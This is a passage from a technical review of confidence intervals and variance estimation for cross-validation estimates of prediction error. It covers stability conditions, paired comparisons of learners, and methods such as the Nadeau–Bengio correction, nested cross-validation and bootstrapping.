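The same argument extends to the deployed model's risk, which varies just as little because the deployed model is also a fitted model. The only other difference is the bias from training on fewer observations, which must be of smaller order than 1/√n. Iyengar and colleagues show when this condition fails for K-fold cross-validation with slow-learning models and why leave-one-out is safer for them.

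With many features, the targets can still differ. For least squares with p growing in proportion to n, Bates and colleagues found that the deployed-model risk has variance of order 1/n. The Efron–Stein inequality then implies that replacing one training point typically changes the risk by at least order 1/n, so Lei's condition cannot hold, even though the learner minimises the reported loss.

O'Connell and Speiser restate the condition in terms of the influences. The two targets, expected risk and fold-model risk, coincide to first order when σ_T² = 0, but the two limiting variances agree under the weaker condition σ_T² + 2c_VT = 0. For example, suppose a model that predicts Ȳ_T has the invented score Y − 2Ȳ_T on a new outcome. The cross-validation estimate is then −Ȳ, the expected risk is −μ and the fold-model risk is μ − 2Ȳ. The estimate misses the fold-model risk by Ȳ − μ and the expected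 risk by μ − Ȳ. These errors differ only in sign, so the same naive interval is valid for either target, even though the targets are 2|Ȳ − μ| apart.

### Weaker conditions

Cross-fitting, a close relative of cross-validation, estimates an unknown function on one part of the data and uses it to compute an average on the rest. The standard theory requires the fitted function to converge quickly to a fixed target, but Lei reports that stability can replace some of this requirement. Chen and co-authors (2022) report that a stable fit may make the split unnecessary. Zhang and co-authors (2024) show that stability can be enough for valid one-sided inference even when the fitted function does not converge.

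O'Connell and Speiser's 2026 theorem instead weakens the stability requirement. The theorems for the expected risk described so far assume that the joint effects of several observations become negligible. O'Connell and Speiser use a normal approximation that Chatterjee published in 2008 for general functions of independent inputs, so joint effects can remain part of the limiting variance. For a given set of splits, their main conditions are:

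- n times the variance of the estimate converges to a constant.
- No single observation moves the estimate by more than a vanishing share of its standard deviation.
- The effect of one observation depends only weakly on the others, or strongly on only a few of them.

One-nearest-neighbour regression can satisfy these conditions because each training outcome affects only the predictions near it. The parity learner violates the second condition because changing one label can move its leave-one-out estimate from 0 to 1. The majority rule with coin-toss labels also violates the second condition because a single label can change a fold model's prediction for every input.

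The theorem gives a normal limit but no variance estimate. For nearest neighbours, an interval with the full variance is valid, but the naive estimate is not consistent for that variance. When joint effects are negligible, the limiting variance reduces to τ², which agrees term by term with Austern and Zhou, and O'Connell and Speiser require only that the influences converge. Their theorem also covers repeated random splits and the AUC, which has its own versions of the three terms. With a fixed number of random splits, an interval has to include an additional variance term.

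### Targets, conditions and variances

Every row of the table assumes that the observations are independent draws from one population and that the relevant influences satisfy a tail condition. "Smaller than" means of smaller order as n grows.

| Target | Condition on the learner | Limit of n × variance | Is the naive estimate from individual losses consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold-model risk, any K | S_loss smaller than σ_V²/n (Bayle and colleagues) | σ_V² | Yes, if S_ms is also smaller than Kσ_V²/n; the within-fold version does not need this but requires K < n |
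| Fold-model risk, fixed K | A fitted model's loss differs from the validation influence by nearly the same amount for every observation (Bayle and colleagues) | σ_V² | Yes for 0–1 loss if the classifier converges; no general proof |
| Expected risk, when the fitted models' risks barely vary | S_ms smaller than σ_V²/n and E[Δ_R²] smaller than σ_V²/n² (Lei) | σ_V² | Yes |
| Deployed-model risk | As in the row above, with a training-size bias smaller than 1/√n | σ_V² | Yes |
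| Expected risk in general | S_ms smaller than τ²/n and Q smaller than τ²/n³ (Lei); related conditions in Austern and Zhou | τ² = σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c_VT | Only if σ_T² + 2c_VT tends to zero |
| Expected risk, with lasting joint effects | No observation dominates, and strong interactions involve only a few observations (O'Connell and Speiser) | τ² plus the contribution of joint effects | Generally not |

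## Comparing two learners

Analysts often use cross-validation to choose between two learners rather than to measure one. They run both on the same folds and subtract the losses, so each observation contributes

d_i = held-out loss of learner A on observation i − held-out loss of learner B on observation i

The average of the d_i estimates the difference between the two fold-model risks. The theory of the previous sections still applies with d_i in place of e_i, but σ_V² is now the variance of a difference and can be very small. The limit theorem requires S_loss to be small relative to σ_V², so this condition can fail for the comparison of two stable learners even if it holds for each learner alone.

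Suppose classifier A makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 observations and B makes 180. They share 160 of these mistakes, so d_i is zero for 940 observations. The variance of the d_i is 0.060, compared with 0.160 and 0.148 for the separate losses. The estimated difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.77, or 2.6 standard errors from zero. Treating the two error rates as independent would give a standard error of 1.75 points, and the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The paired comparison is more precise because the shared mistakes cancel, but this gain is real only if the naive formula is valid for the differences.

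Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, express the condition as a ratio, the relative loss stability:

r = t × S_loss / σ_V²

A comparison is relatively stable if r goes to zero as the sample grows. The departure from independence in the limit theorem has variance at most 1.5r times σ_V².

### Two thresholds

An invented example shows how r can grow for two nearly identical learners. Each observation consists of two independent normal measurements with variance 1, U with mean 5 and V with mean 0. Learner A predicts each measurement by soft-thresholding its training average, which means moving the average 1/√t towards zero, or predicting zero if the average is within 1/√t of zero. Learner B does the same with a shift of 1/√t + 1/t. With t = 90, the shifts are 0.105 and 0.117. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

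For U, the two predictions differ by 1/t in almost every sample, so σ_V² equals 4/t². For V, both predictions are usually zero. In roughly 30% of samples, the average of V is beyond the thresholds and the predictions differ by up to 1/t, in a direction that depends on the sign of the average. These differences cancel when averaged over training sets, so V adds nothing to σ_V². But V adds to S_loss, because swapping one training value moves the average across a threshold with probability of order 1/√t and can then change the difference by 1/t. S_loss is therefore of order t^(−5/2), and r is of order √t.

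| Training size t | r for learner A alone | r for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.029 | 3.7 |
| 900 | 0.0029 | 12 |
| 9,000 | 0.00029 | 38 |

With ten folds and t = 90, the variance of the estimated difference around its fold-model value is 1.67 × σ_V²/n, while the within-fold variance estimate averages only 1.28 × σ_V²/n. The true variance is 30% larger than the average estimate, and the gap is 31% in the limit, so more data does not help. The gap is still much smaller than one would expect from r, because the bound is loose.

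### The tests of 1998

Thomas Dietterich's 1998 paper on comparing classifiers is the source of two tests that are still popular. One of them, the cross-validated t-test, divides the average difference by the naive standard error computed from the K fold averages and compares the result with Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

The 5×2-fold test splits the sample into halves at random, trains both learners on each half and tests them on the other, and repeats this for five random splits. Each split gives two average differences between the learners, and the sum of their squared deviations from their mean is a variance estimate. The test statistic is the average difference from one half of the first split, divided by the square root of the mean of the five variance estimates. It is compared with Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

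According to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Dietterich found the 5×2-fold test more powerful than two simpler ones: a comparison of the two error proportions, and McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that exactly one classifier gets right. But neither of his cross-validation tests has a proof that its error rate is correct. A t distribution requires independent terms, and both tests reuse the same n observations. The 5×2-fold test also wastes information because its numerator uses the losses of only half the sample.

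### Error rates on real data

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* proposes a test of whether A has a lower fold-model risk than B. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that it does if the average difference, A minus B, is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. The standard error comes from the within-fold or all-pairs estimate. The test is valid in the limit if the comparison is relatively stable and the differences satisfy a tail condition.

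The experiments used the Higgs and flight-delay data described earlier, with the same strongly regularised forest, network and linear model. For every pair of learners, Bayle and co-authors sorted the 500 samples by which learner's fold models had the lower true risk. The size of a test is its rejection rate in samples where the claimed improvement is false, and its power is its rejection rate in samples where the improvement is real. They reported a rate only when they had at least 25 samples to compute it.

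For the representative pairs, such as logistic regression against the network, every test had size below 5%. The new test was consistently the most powerful, and the hold-out test was much weaker. Replacing the Higgs labels with labels drawn from a known logistic model did not change the ranking.

The power result is informative, but the size requirement was easy to meet. Even the uncorrected t-test on repeated random splits kept its type I error below 5%, although its confidence intervals had far too little coverage in the same study. A one-sided test reaches its nominal error rate only when the two risks are equal. If A is clearly worse than B, even a badly calibrated test will rarely declare A better.

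The less stable network and forest described earlier each had good intervals on their own, but when Bayle and co-authors compared the two, every test except the hold-out test rejected too often. The variance of the standardised difference was much larger than 1, which by their theorem can happen only when S_loss is large relative to σ_V²/n. They suspected that instability also caused the older tests to fail, but could not be certain, because there is no theory of when those tests should work.

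### Soft-thresholding and the lasso

The 2025 paper proves that such a failure can occur with simple learners and ideal data. The outcomes follow a linear model with independent standard normal features and normal noise of variance σ², and at least one true coefficient is zero. Learner A fits least squares and soft-thresholds every coefficient at λ/t. Learner B uses (λ + δ)/t, where δ is a constant. The value of λ grows with the sample, but no faster than √t. Bayle and colleagues show that

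- t² × σ_V² tends to 4δ²σ² times the number of nonzero coefficients
- S_loss is at least of order t^(−5/2)
- r is therefore at least of order √t

For either learner alone, σ_V² tends to 2σ⁴ and r shrinks like 1/t. The mechanism is the same as in the example with U and V. Nonzero coefficients produce the stable part of the difference, and zero coefficients produce the switching. A single zero coefficient is enough to cause switching. Because the theorem is a negative result, its idealised assumptions make it stronger.

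Bayle and colleagues extend the theorem to the lasso, which is close to soft-thresholding when the features are nearly uncorrelated in the sample. The two sets of coefficients typically differ by order λ/t^(3/2), and the argument in the appendix needs this difference to be smaller than the instability. If λ is of order √t, however, the difference is of order 1/t, while the instability is only of order t^(−5/4) on the same root-mean-square scale. The argument therefore seems to cover only penalties that grow more slowly than t^(1/4), and for larger penalties the evidence is the simulation.

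The simulation had ten features, four with true coefficients of 3, 1, −5 and 3 and six with coefficients of zero, and the noise had standard deviation 10. Bayle and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on samples of 100 to 100,000, with λ = √t and δ = 1, and estimated S_loss and σ_V² from five million random draws. In the comparison of two soft-thresholding learners, σ_V² fell like 1/t², S_loss fell like t^(−5/2), and r rose like √t, consistent with the theorem.

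They also repeated cross-validation 50,000 times at each sample size. The estimated difference looked normally distributed around the true one, but its variance was too large. The within-fold variance estimate was above σ_V² but below the actual variance, as in the U and V example, so intervals were too short even in the largest samples. The lasso results followed the same pattern when an inner cross-validation chose λ within each training set. The chosen values were close to a constant times √t, so the theorem covers the range of penalties that analysts would use in practice.

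How much a false finding matters depends on how the analyst uses the result. In the U and V example with 100 observations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.003, while each learner's risk is about 2 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2. A false finding would therefore typically involve a difference well under 1% of the risk. Choosing the wrong penalty because of it would barely increase the risk, but a published claim of significant improvement over a baseline may be false.

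When each learner is stable on its own, a safe alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each risk and combine the two. The lower endpoint for the difference is the first risk's lower endpoint minus the second's upper endpoint, and the upper endpoint is the first's upper endpoint minus the second's lower endpoint. This interval covers the difference at least 95% of the time in the limit, because each of the two intervals misses its risk at most 2.5% of the time. But it ignores the correlation between the learners. For the two classifiers with 200 and 180 mistakes, it runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points, while the paired interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. In the soft-thresholding simulation, it was several orders of magnitude wider than the paired interval. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether a tighter interval is possible when only the individual learners are known to be stable.

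### Comparisons that remain stable

The same paper reports two stable comparisons. With ridge regression in place of soft-thresholding, S_loss for the difference fell like 1/t⁴ and σ_V² like 1/t², so r decreased. Ridge shrinks each coefficient proportionally, without a threshold, so the difference between two ridge fits changes little when one observation changes. Soft-thresholding also gave a stable comparison when all ten true coefficients were nonzero.

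Even with a smooth learner, however, there must be a real difference to detect. If ridge shrinks a training average whose true mean is zero, the gap between two such fits averages to zero over training sets, so σ_V² is zero and r is infinite.

Lei is more optimistic about vanishing variances. He argues that the stability condition remains meaningful when the difference in loss shrinks, since it only requires that the change from replacing one observation be smaller than the difference itself by more than a factor of √n. He tests this on a regression with infinitely many independent features whose true coefficients shrink like j^(−(1+a)/2), where j is the feature's position and a is positive. Each learner estimates the coefficients of the first J features and sets the rest to zero. The risk is lowest when J is of order n^(1/(1+a)).

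Suppose the two learners keep J_1 and J_2 features, with J_1 smaller than J_2. Under bounded features and noise, Lei's bound implies that r is at most of order

J_2 × J_1^a / n

when neither learner keeps far too many features. With a = 1 and n = 10,000, the best J is around 100. Leaving out constants, the ratio is 0.05 for a comparison of 10 features with 50, and 2 for a comparison of 100 with 200. The comparison is therefore stable when both learners are too simple, or when one of them is much too simple. The guarantee is lost once both learners keep at least the best number of features.

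Lei connects this to the familiar observation that, in practice, cross-validation is good at rejecting models that are too simple but poor at rejecting models that are slightly too complex. For example, suppose the true mean of an outcome is zero, A always predicts zero, and B predicts the training average, thereby fitting one superfluous coefficient. B always has the higher risk. But leave-one-out cross-validation prefers B whenever n times the squared sample average exceeds roughly twice the variance, which happens in about 16% of samples for normal outcomes, however large n is. The difference in loss has σ_V² = 0 here, so no normal approximation is available for the comparison.

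### Many models at once

An analyst with several candidates can report a set of models that the data cannot distinguish from the best one. Lei proposed a method of this kind in 2020, and Kissel and Lei extended the theory in 2022 with normal approximations that hold jointly for many models. In the version based on differences, a model q stays in the set if, for every competitor s,

CV_q − CV_s ≤ u × σ̂_qs / √n

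where CV_q is the cross-validation estimate for model q, σ̂_qs is the standard deviation of the differences in held-out loss, and u is the upper 5% point of the maximum of several correlated normal variables. The correlations come from the data. With one competitor u is 1.645, and with nine competitors whose differences are uncorrelated it would be 2.53. High correlation brings it down.

In the limit, the resulting set contains the model with the lowest fold-model risk with probability at least 95%. The theorem requires that the loss differences be stable after they are divided by σ_V, that a tail condition stronger than finite variance hold, and that the instability stay negligible when multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the number of models. Lei acknowledges that the stability condition is harder to meet when models are very similar, such as one algorithm with two nearby tuning values,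 because σ_V is then tiny. The lasso comparison has this problem, and adding more candidates does not remove it.

The set can also correct cross-validation's preference for superfluous variables. For linear regression with a fixed number of features, Lei proves that the smallest model in the set contains exactly the right variables with probability tending to one, if the allowed error probability shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/n. Choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation estimate does not achieve this for any K. The proof uses a set based on a separate interval for each model's risk. These intervals have widths of order 1/√n or slightly more, whereas a superfluous variable raises the risk by only order 1/n, so the set keeps the correct smaller model. It excludes models that omit a needed variable because their risk is higher by a constant. Lei expects a similar result for the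 set based on differences, but the example with one superfluous coefficient suggests that its stability condition would be hard to meet.

### Classes of models

An analyst may want to know whether any simple model could match a complex one, for instance whether some linear model predicts as well as the best random forest. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, test this by fitting one model from each class and comparing them with a paired test like the one above. Because the conclusion is about the whole class, the test needs a valid comparison of the two learners and also a fitted model whose risk approaches the lowest in its class, up to a margin the analyst chooses. Otherwise the test may reject a class because of a poor fit. Minimising the training error meets this second requirement in classes that are not too complex, such as those with finite VC dimension.

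With K-fold cross-validation, Cecil and Mentch also require that S_loss, computed for the difference, be of smaller order than σ_V²/n, as in the limit theorem. This condition is unnecessary with a single hold-out split because the models are fixed before testing.

In one of their simulations, the requirement of a good fit was not met. The outcome depended on three of six correlated features, and the candidates were all 63 non-empty subsets of the features, with 200 observations. The nominal error rate was 10%, but with random forests of 30 trees, the tests wrongly excluded the correct subset more often than that when the variance of the signal was at most twice that of the noise. This happened with the hold-out split as well as with ten-fold cross-validation, so instability cannot be the whole explanation. Cecil and Mentch attribute the excess errors to forests that were still far from the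 best in their class at that sample size.

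## Other ways to estimate the variance

The naive estimate can be badly wrong when the learner is unstable at the given sample size, or when the target is the expected risk and the training terms σ_T² and c_VT are not negligible. An analyst cannot recover the missing part of the variance from the held-out losses of one run, and has to guess a covariance or fit more models. Guessing requires no extra fits but can be wrong, while refitting can take thousands of fits. The available methods also measure error around different targets.

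### Repeating K-fold cross-validation

The training-average example showed that the spread between repeated K-fold runs is far too small to use as an error bar. O'Connell and Speiser explain why with a formula that holds exactly at every sample size. For R independent partitions into K folds,

Var(average of the R runs) = sampling variance + split noise / R

The sampling variance is the variance across data sets of the estimate averaged over all possible partitions. The split noise is the variance of the estimate across partitions of the same data set, averaged over data sets. The spread between repeated runs estimates only the split noise.

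Averaging cross-validation over several random partitions can still make the error estimate itself more precise. The gain is noticeable when the noise from the random split is of the same order as the total variance, which can happen for learners whose observations act jointly, such as one-nearest-neighbour regression.

### Random splits and a guessed correlation

The spread of the average test loss across independent random splits is more useful. These splits test some observations more often than others, so the spread is large and reflects how much individual losses differ.

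Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, turned the spread between random splits into a variance estimate for the expected risk at the training size. Suppose an analyst makes S random splits, each with a fraction p of the data for training and q = 1 − p for testing. If s² is the sample variance of the S average test losses, then

corrected variance = s² × (1/S + q/p)

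The uncorrected version, which the resampled t-test uses, is s²/S.

The correction follows from a short calculation. If the S averages have variance v and any two have correlation ρ, their mean has variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/S]. Their sample variance has expectation v(1 − ρ), as for fold averages. The ratio of the true variance to this expectation is

1/S + ρ/(1 − ρ)

If ρ were known, the estimate would be unbiased. Nadeau and Bengio guess ρ by treating each loss as if it depended only on the test observation and the training size, not on which observations trained the model. The average losses on two random test sets then have correlation q, because the sets share a fraction q of their observations on average. Substituting q for ρ gives q/p.

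Suppose ten splits with p = 0.9 give an average error rate of 20%, and the ten error rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. The uncorrected standard error is 4/√10 = 1.26 points. The corrected one is 4 × √(0.1 + 0.111) = 1.84 points. With Student's t distribution on nine degrees of freedom, the 95% interval widens from 17.1–22.9% to 15.8–24.2%. If the analyst made 1,000 splits and the standard deviation stayed the same, the uncorrected standard error would fall to 0.13 points, but the corrected one would fall only to 1.34 points.

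The guess is very accurate for the training average. With 100 observations and ten splits, the true correlation is 0.101, compared with the guess of 0.1. The corrected variance averages 0.0389, close to the true value of 0.0391, while the uncorrected variance averages 0.0184.

#### When the guess is right

O'Connell and Speiser worked out in 2026 when the guess holds in general. To first order, the correlation between two random splits is

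ρ = (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c_VT) / (σ_V²/q + σ_T²/p)

This equals q only when 2p·c_VT = (q − p)σ_T². If the learner minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, both sides go to zero and the correction is right in the limit. Otherwise, with a test fraction below one half, the equality holds only if the covariance between an observation's two influences is negative and has exactly the size that satisfies this equation.

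With the constants from their kernel-smoother simulation, ten splits and p = 0.9, the correlation for the Brier score is 0.18 and the corrected variance is 33% too small. For squared error, the correlation is 0.064 and the corrected variance is 25% too large.

More splits do not help. As S grows, n times the corrected variance approaches

σ_V² + (q/p)²σ_T² − 2(q/p)c_VT

With 90% of the data used for training, the ratio of test to training size, q/p, is 1/9, so the training terms contribute almost nothing. The correction accounts for overlap between test sets but mostly ignores the effect of refitting, so with many splits it is close to the naive estimate from one K-fold run.

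The correction also does not suit K-fold cross-validation, whose test sets never overlap. Applied to the ten fold averages in the training-average example, it would give a variance about twice the true one and an error bar about 44% too long.

#### Evidence and a more cautious version

In the earlier conference version of *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition problem. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a pool of 20,000 and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule. They had distorted the rule's distance measure to make it about as inaccurate as the tree. At a nominal error rate of 10%, the uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far too often, while the corrected test rejected them at close to the nominal rate. The corrected test was also more powerful than Dietterich's 5×2-fold test. Using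 more than 15 splits added little power.

The result is encouraging because these learners switch abruptly between predictions, but it comes from one population and one loss. The correction requires no model fits beyond those for the S splits.

They also proposed a method that deliberately overestimates the variance. The analyst divides the data into two random halves, runs all S splits within each half, and takes half the squared difference between the two results. The halves are independent, so this is an unbiased estimate of the variance at the smaller sample size. The analyst repeats this for M random divisions and averages the estimates. With S = 15 and M = 10, the method takes 300 extra fits, each on less than half the data.

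The half-sample method assumes that the variance falls as the training set grows, which Nadeau and Bengio conjecture is usually true. The assumption holds for the training average. With 100 observations, ten splits and test sets of ten, the half-sample variance is 0.0597 and the true variance is 0.0391, so the error bar is about 24% too long. Bates and colleagues expect half-sample estimates to be much too conservative in general.

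Markatou and co-authors published moment-based approximations in 2005. According to Bates and colleagues, these do not address the covariance between folds that causes the problem, because they use only the sample size and higher moments of the errors.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues estimate the error around the deployed-model risk by fitting many more models. They call the method nested cross-validation, a name that analysts also use for a different procedure that tunes a model in an inner loop and tests it in an outer one.

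The method sets part of the data aside and works with the rest. Let A be the cross-validation estimate calculated on the rest, R the risk of the single model fitted to all of the rest, and H that model's average loss on the part set aside. Then

E[(A − R)²] = E[(A − H)²] − E[(H − R)²]

The left side is the mean squared error the analyst wants, but for a slightly smaller sample. The identity holds because H is an ordinary hold-out estimate of R. Once the training data are fixed, A − R is fixed and H − R averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. The analyst can estimate both terms on the right, since A and H are observed and H − R has the variance of an average of independent losses.

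The steps are:

1. Divide the data into K random folds and set one aside.
2. In the inner loop, run (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on the other folds to get A.
3. Fit one model to all of those folds and test it on the fold set aside to get H.
4. Record (A − H)², and the sample variance of the m losses behind H divided by m.
5. In the outer loop, do this for every fold, then repeat everything for many random partitions.

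The average of the first recorded quantity minus the average of the second is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on n(K − 1)/K observations. Bates and colleagues multiply it by (K − 1)/K to adjust for the full sample size, so the result is only approximately unbiased. The unbiased estimate does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers only estimates computed from the held-out losses of a single run.

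In the training-average example with 100 observations and ten folds, the two averages have expectations of 0.228 and 0.204. Their difference is 0.0234, and the adjustment gives 0.0211, close to the true mean squared error of 0.0209. But the difference is only about a tenth of either average, so a 1% error in one of them changes the difference by about 10%. Bates and colleagues found that they needed about 200 random partitions for a stable result.

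Nested cross-validation also restricts the final standard error to between the naive one and √K times the naive one, to rule out implausible values. A nested interval is therefore never shorter than one that uses the naive standard error.

The inner models train on only K − 2 folds, so the average inner loss tends to be too high. To correct for this, Bates and colleagues assume that the risk at training size s has the form a + b/s, and subtract

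(1 + (K − 2)/K) × (average inner loss − ordinary cross-validation estimate)

#### Simulations

Their leading example is a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which matter. The learner is logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and the best possible classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Naive intervals meant to miss 10% of the time missed 31%. The naive variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

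The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the risk of the deployed model, and how wide the nested intervals were relative to the naive ones. The first sparse logistic regression row is a close variant of the leading example.

| Setting | Naive misses | Nested misses | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, n = 100, 20 features, lowest possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
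| Logistic regression, n = 100, 20 features, lowest possible error 22.5% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic regression, n = 90, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression, n = 200, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse logistic regression, n = 90, correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Lasso, n = 50, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso, n = 100, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
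| Crime rates of US communities, n = 50, 99 features | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates of US communities, n = 100, 99 features | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |

The last two rows use real data. Bates and colleagues drew small samples from about 2,000 communities and used the rest to measure the true risk.

Nested intervals were better than naive intervals in every row, though not always accurate. They missed too often in the smallest samples and were too wide for the lasso with 100 observations. For ordinary least squares with 20 features, the naive intervals had poor coverage until the sample reached 400, while the nested intervals were accurate or slightly too wide at every size.

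A single hold-out split requires much less computation but performed worse on small samples. With an 80/20 split and a final refit on all the data, its intervals were more than twice as wide as the naive ones in every simulated setting in the table. For the crime data with 50 observations, they did not contain the deployed-model risk 34% of the time.

#### What nested cross-validation does not correct

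Bates and colleagues chose the deployed-model risk because the identity gives its mean squared error directly, and they did not know how to get a similar estimate for the expected risk. In their simulations, the intervals covered both risks about equally well, but this need not hold when the training terms are large.

With the invented score Y + Ȳ_T, the cross-validation estimate differs from the deployed model's risk by Ȳ − μ and from the expected risk by twice that. Nested cross-validation would correctly estimate the variance of the first difference as about σ²/n, but the naive estimate is roughly the same and takes less computation. An interval based on either estimate would cover the expected risk only about 67% of the time.

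Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. With ten folds, each partition requires fitting the model on 55 different training sets, ten that leave out one fold and 45 that leave out two. Using 200 partitions therefore takes 11,000 fits, which Bates and colleagues put at about 1,000 times as many as ordinary cross-validation. It was still practical for their small data sets, taking between 6 and 46 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds or less for an ordinary run.

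### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

A bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. It draws many new samples from the observed data, repeats the calculation on each, and uses the spread of the results as a standard error. Unlike the spread between partitions, this spread includes the variation that comes from having a different data set.

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) applies the bootstrap to repeated random splits, with the expected risk at the training size as the target. An ordinary bootstrap sample contains several copies of some observations, and if one copy is used to train a model and another to test it, the test loss is too low. Reweighting the observations instead of copying them avoids this, because each observation then falls entirely on one side of a split.

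The other obstacle is the number of fits. A cross-validation estimate from random splits often averages several hundred of them. With 400 splits for each of 400 reweighted data sets, the analyst would have to fit 160,000 models. With only a few splits per data set, the noise from splitting would inflate the spread. Cai and colleagues use few splits and remove this noise with a random-effects model:

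result of split j on data set b = overall mean + effect of data set b + noise of split j

The goal is to estimate the variance of the data-set effect. If each data set has J splits, the variance of the data-set averages equals the variance of the effect plus 1/J times the variance of the split noise. The analyst can estimate the split-noise variance from the differences between splits of the same data set, then subtract its contribution.

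Suppose the reweighted data sets behave like fresh samples of 100, with 20 splits for each. In the training-average figures, the variance is 0.0207 for the data-set effect and 0.184 for a single split's noise, so the averages have variance 0.0207 + 0.184/20 = 0.0299. Without the subtraction, the variance estimate would be 45% too large. Even with 400 data sets, which take 8,000 fits, the random error is about 10% in the corrected variance and 5% in the standard error. This agrees with O'Connell and Speiser's judgement that the method needs thousands of fits.

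The bootstrap includes the training terms, which the naive estimate omits and the Nadeau–Bengio correction mostly omits. One of Cai and colleagues' applications is a linear regression fitted by minimising squared error but evaluated by mean absolute error. The same kind of mismatch made the naive variance 41% too small in the waiting-time example.

The method also works when the result is not an average of individual losses. In another application, a model recommends which patients to treat, and the analyst wants the treatment's average benefit among patients who would be recommended it. This benefit is a difference between treated and untreated groups, so individual patients have no losses to put into the naive formula.

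O'Connell and Speiser point out several limits of the bootstrap. It relies on a first-order expansion, so it leaves out joint effects that remain in large samples, as in one-nearest-neighbour regression. It also removes all the split noise, so an analyst who reports an estimate from only a few random splits has to add that noise back. Finally, it requires that training on reweighted observations affect the learner in the same way as training on a new sample. That is plausible for a regression that minimises a weighted loss, but one-nearest neighbour makes the same predictions whether a training observation has weight 1 or 3.

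#### Other resampling methods

Austern and Zhou estimate the variance for the expected risk by repeatedly running leave-one-out cross-validation on data sets of half the original size. According to Bates and colleagues, this estimate is asymptotically correct, so observations from outside the sample are not always necessary when the target is the expected risk. But it requires too many model fits to be practical for most learners, and it converges slowly. For least squares with 20 features and 200 observations, its intervals were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation, and they became reasonable only at around 800 observations.

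An older approach, the out-of-bag estimate, replaces cross-validation by fitting models to bootstrap samples and testing each on the observations its sample omits. Efron and Tibshirani derived a standard error for it in 1997 from each observation's estimated influence. Their .632 estimate combines the out-of-bag error with the training error to reduce bias. Bates and colleagues rescaled the standard error to fit the .632 estimate and found acceptable coverage. In the sparse classification problem, the intervals were narrower than those from nested cross-validation and missed the deployed-model risk 7% of the time, compared with 14%. But the .632 estimate can be badly biased. For the crime data with 50 observations, it averaged 0.047 when the true error was 0.029. Its intervals were three times as wide as the naive ones, which kept the misses to 9%.

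O'Connell and Speiser suggest drawing new data sets from an estimated model of the population and rerunning cross-validation on each with the same splits. This would reproduce every part of the variance, including the joint effects and the noise from uneven splits, but only as accurately as the analyst can model the population.

### Comparing the methods

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their inventors, who tested them on a few problems each. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, which they describe as the first of its size. It covered 13 interval methods on 19 tabular regression and classification problems, with seven learners and eight loss functions. Testing several losses matters because changing only the loss can change the sign of a method's error, as it does for the naive estimate and the Nadeau–Bengio correction with the kernel smoother. A method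 with good coverage for one learner and loss may therefore fail for the same learner with a different loss.

The methods' computing times differ by a factor of about a thousand. The table shows how long each method would take with the settings discussed above if each fit took one minute and the fits ran one at a time.

| Method | Target | Model fits | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
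| Naive estimate, one ten-fold run | Fold-model risk | 10 | 10 minutes | Loss stability |
| Corrected random splits, S = 15 | Expected risk | 15 | 15 minutes | Two splits have correlation q |
| Half-sample estimate, S = 15, M = 10 | Expected risk | 315 | Up to 5 hours | Variance falls as the training size grows |
| Bootstrap with 400 data sets and 20 splits | Expected risk | 8,000 | 5.6 days | Reweighted data act like a new sample; joint effects are small |
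| Nested, ten folds, 200 partitions | Deployed-model risk | 11,000 | 7.6 days | Mean squared error scales like 1/n |

The naive intervals fail most clearly in small samples with many features. Penalised linear models take a fraction of a second to fit on such data, so even 11,000 fits are feasible. For a large neural network that takes a day to train, only the first two methods are practical, and neither properly accounts for the effect of refitting on the expected risk.

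## Whether stability can be checked

The naive interval takes little compute, but it is valid for the fold-model risk only if the learner is stable. An analyst could support the assumption of stability with a proof for that learner, a test on data, or a modification that makes any learner stable.

Proofs of stability exist for ridge regression, nearest neighbours and some forms of stochastic gradient descent, but each proof covers only the procedure it describes. The proof that ridge regression with a fixed penalty is uniformly stable does not cover a pipeline that also drops features and tunes its penalty on the data. Uniform stability, the strongest kind, cannot be proved for some learners. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, cite a 2011 result by Xu and co-authors that a learner restricted to sparse models cannot be uniformly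 stable, though it may still be stable on average.

### Testing a learner as a black box

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked whether experiments alone can establish stability. They call a learner (ε, δ)-stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing one of its t training observations changes its prediction for a new observation by at most ε.

The analyst may run the learner any number of times on the original data, on resampled or invented data, and on data sets chosen based on earlier results, but may not use any knowledge of how the learner works internally. The test must also be valid without assumptions about the learner or the population, meaning that it declares an unstable learner stable with probability at most α.

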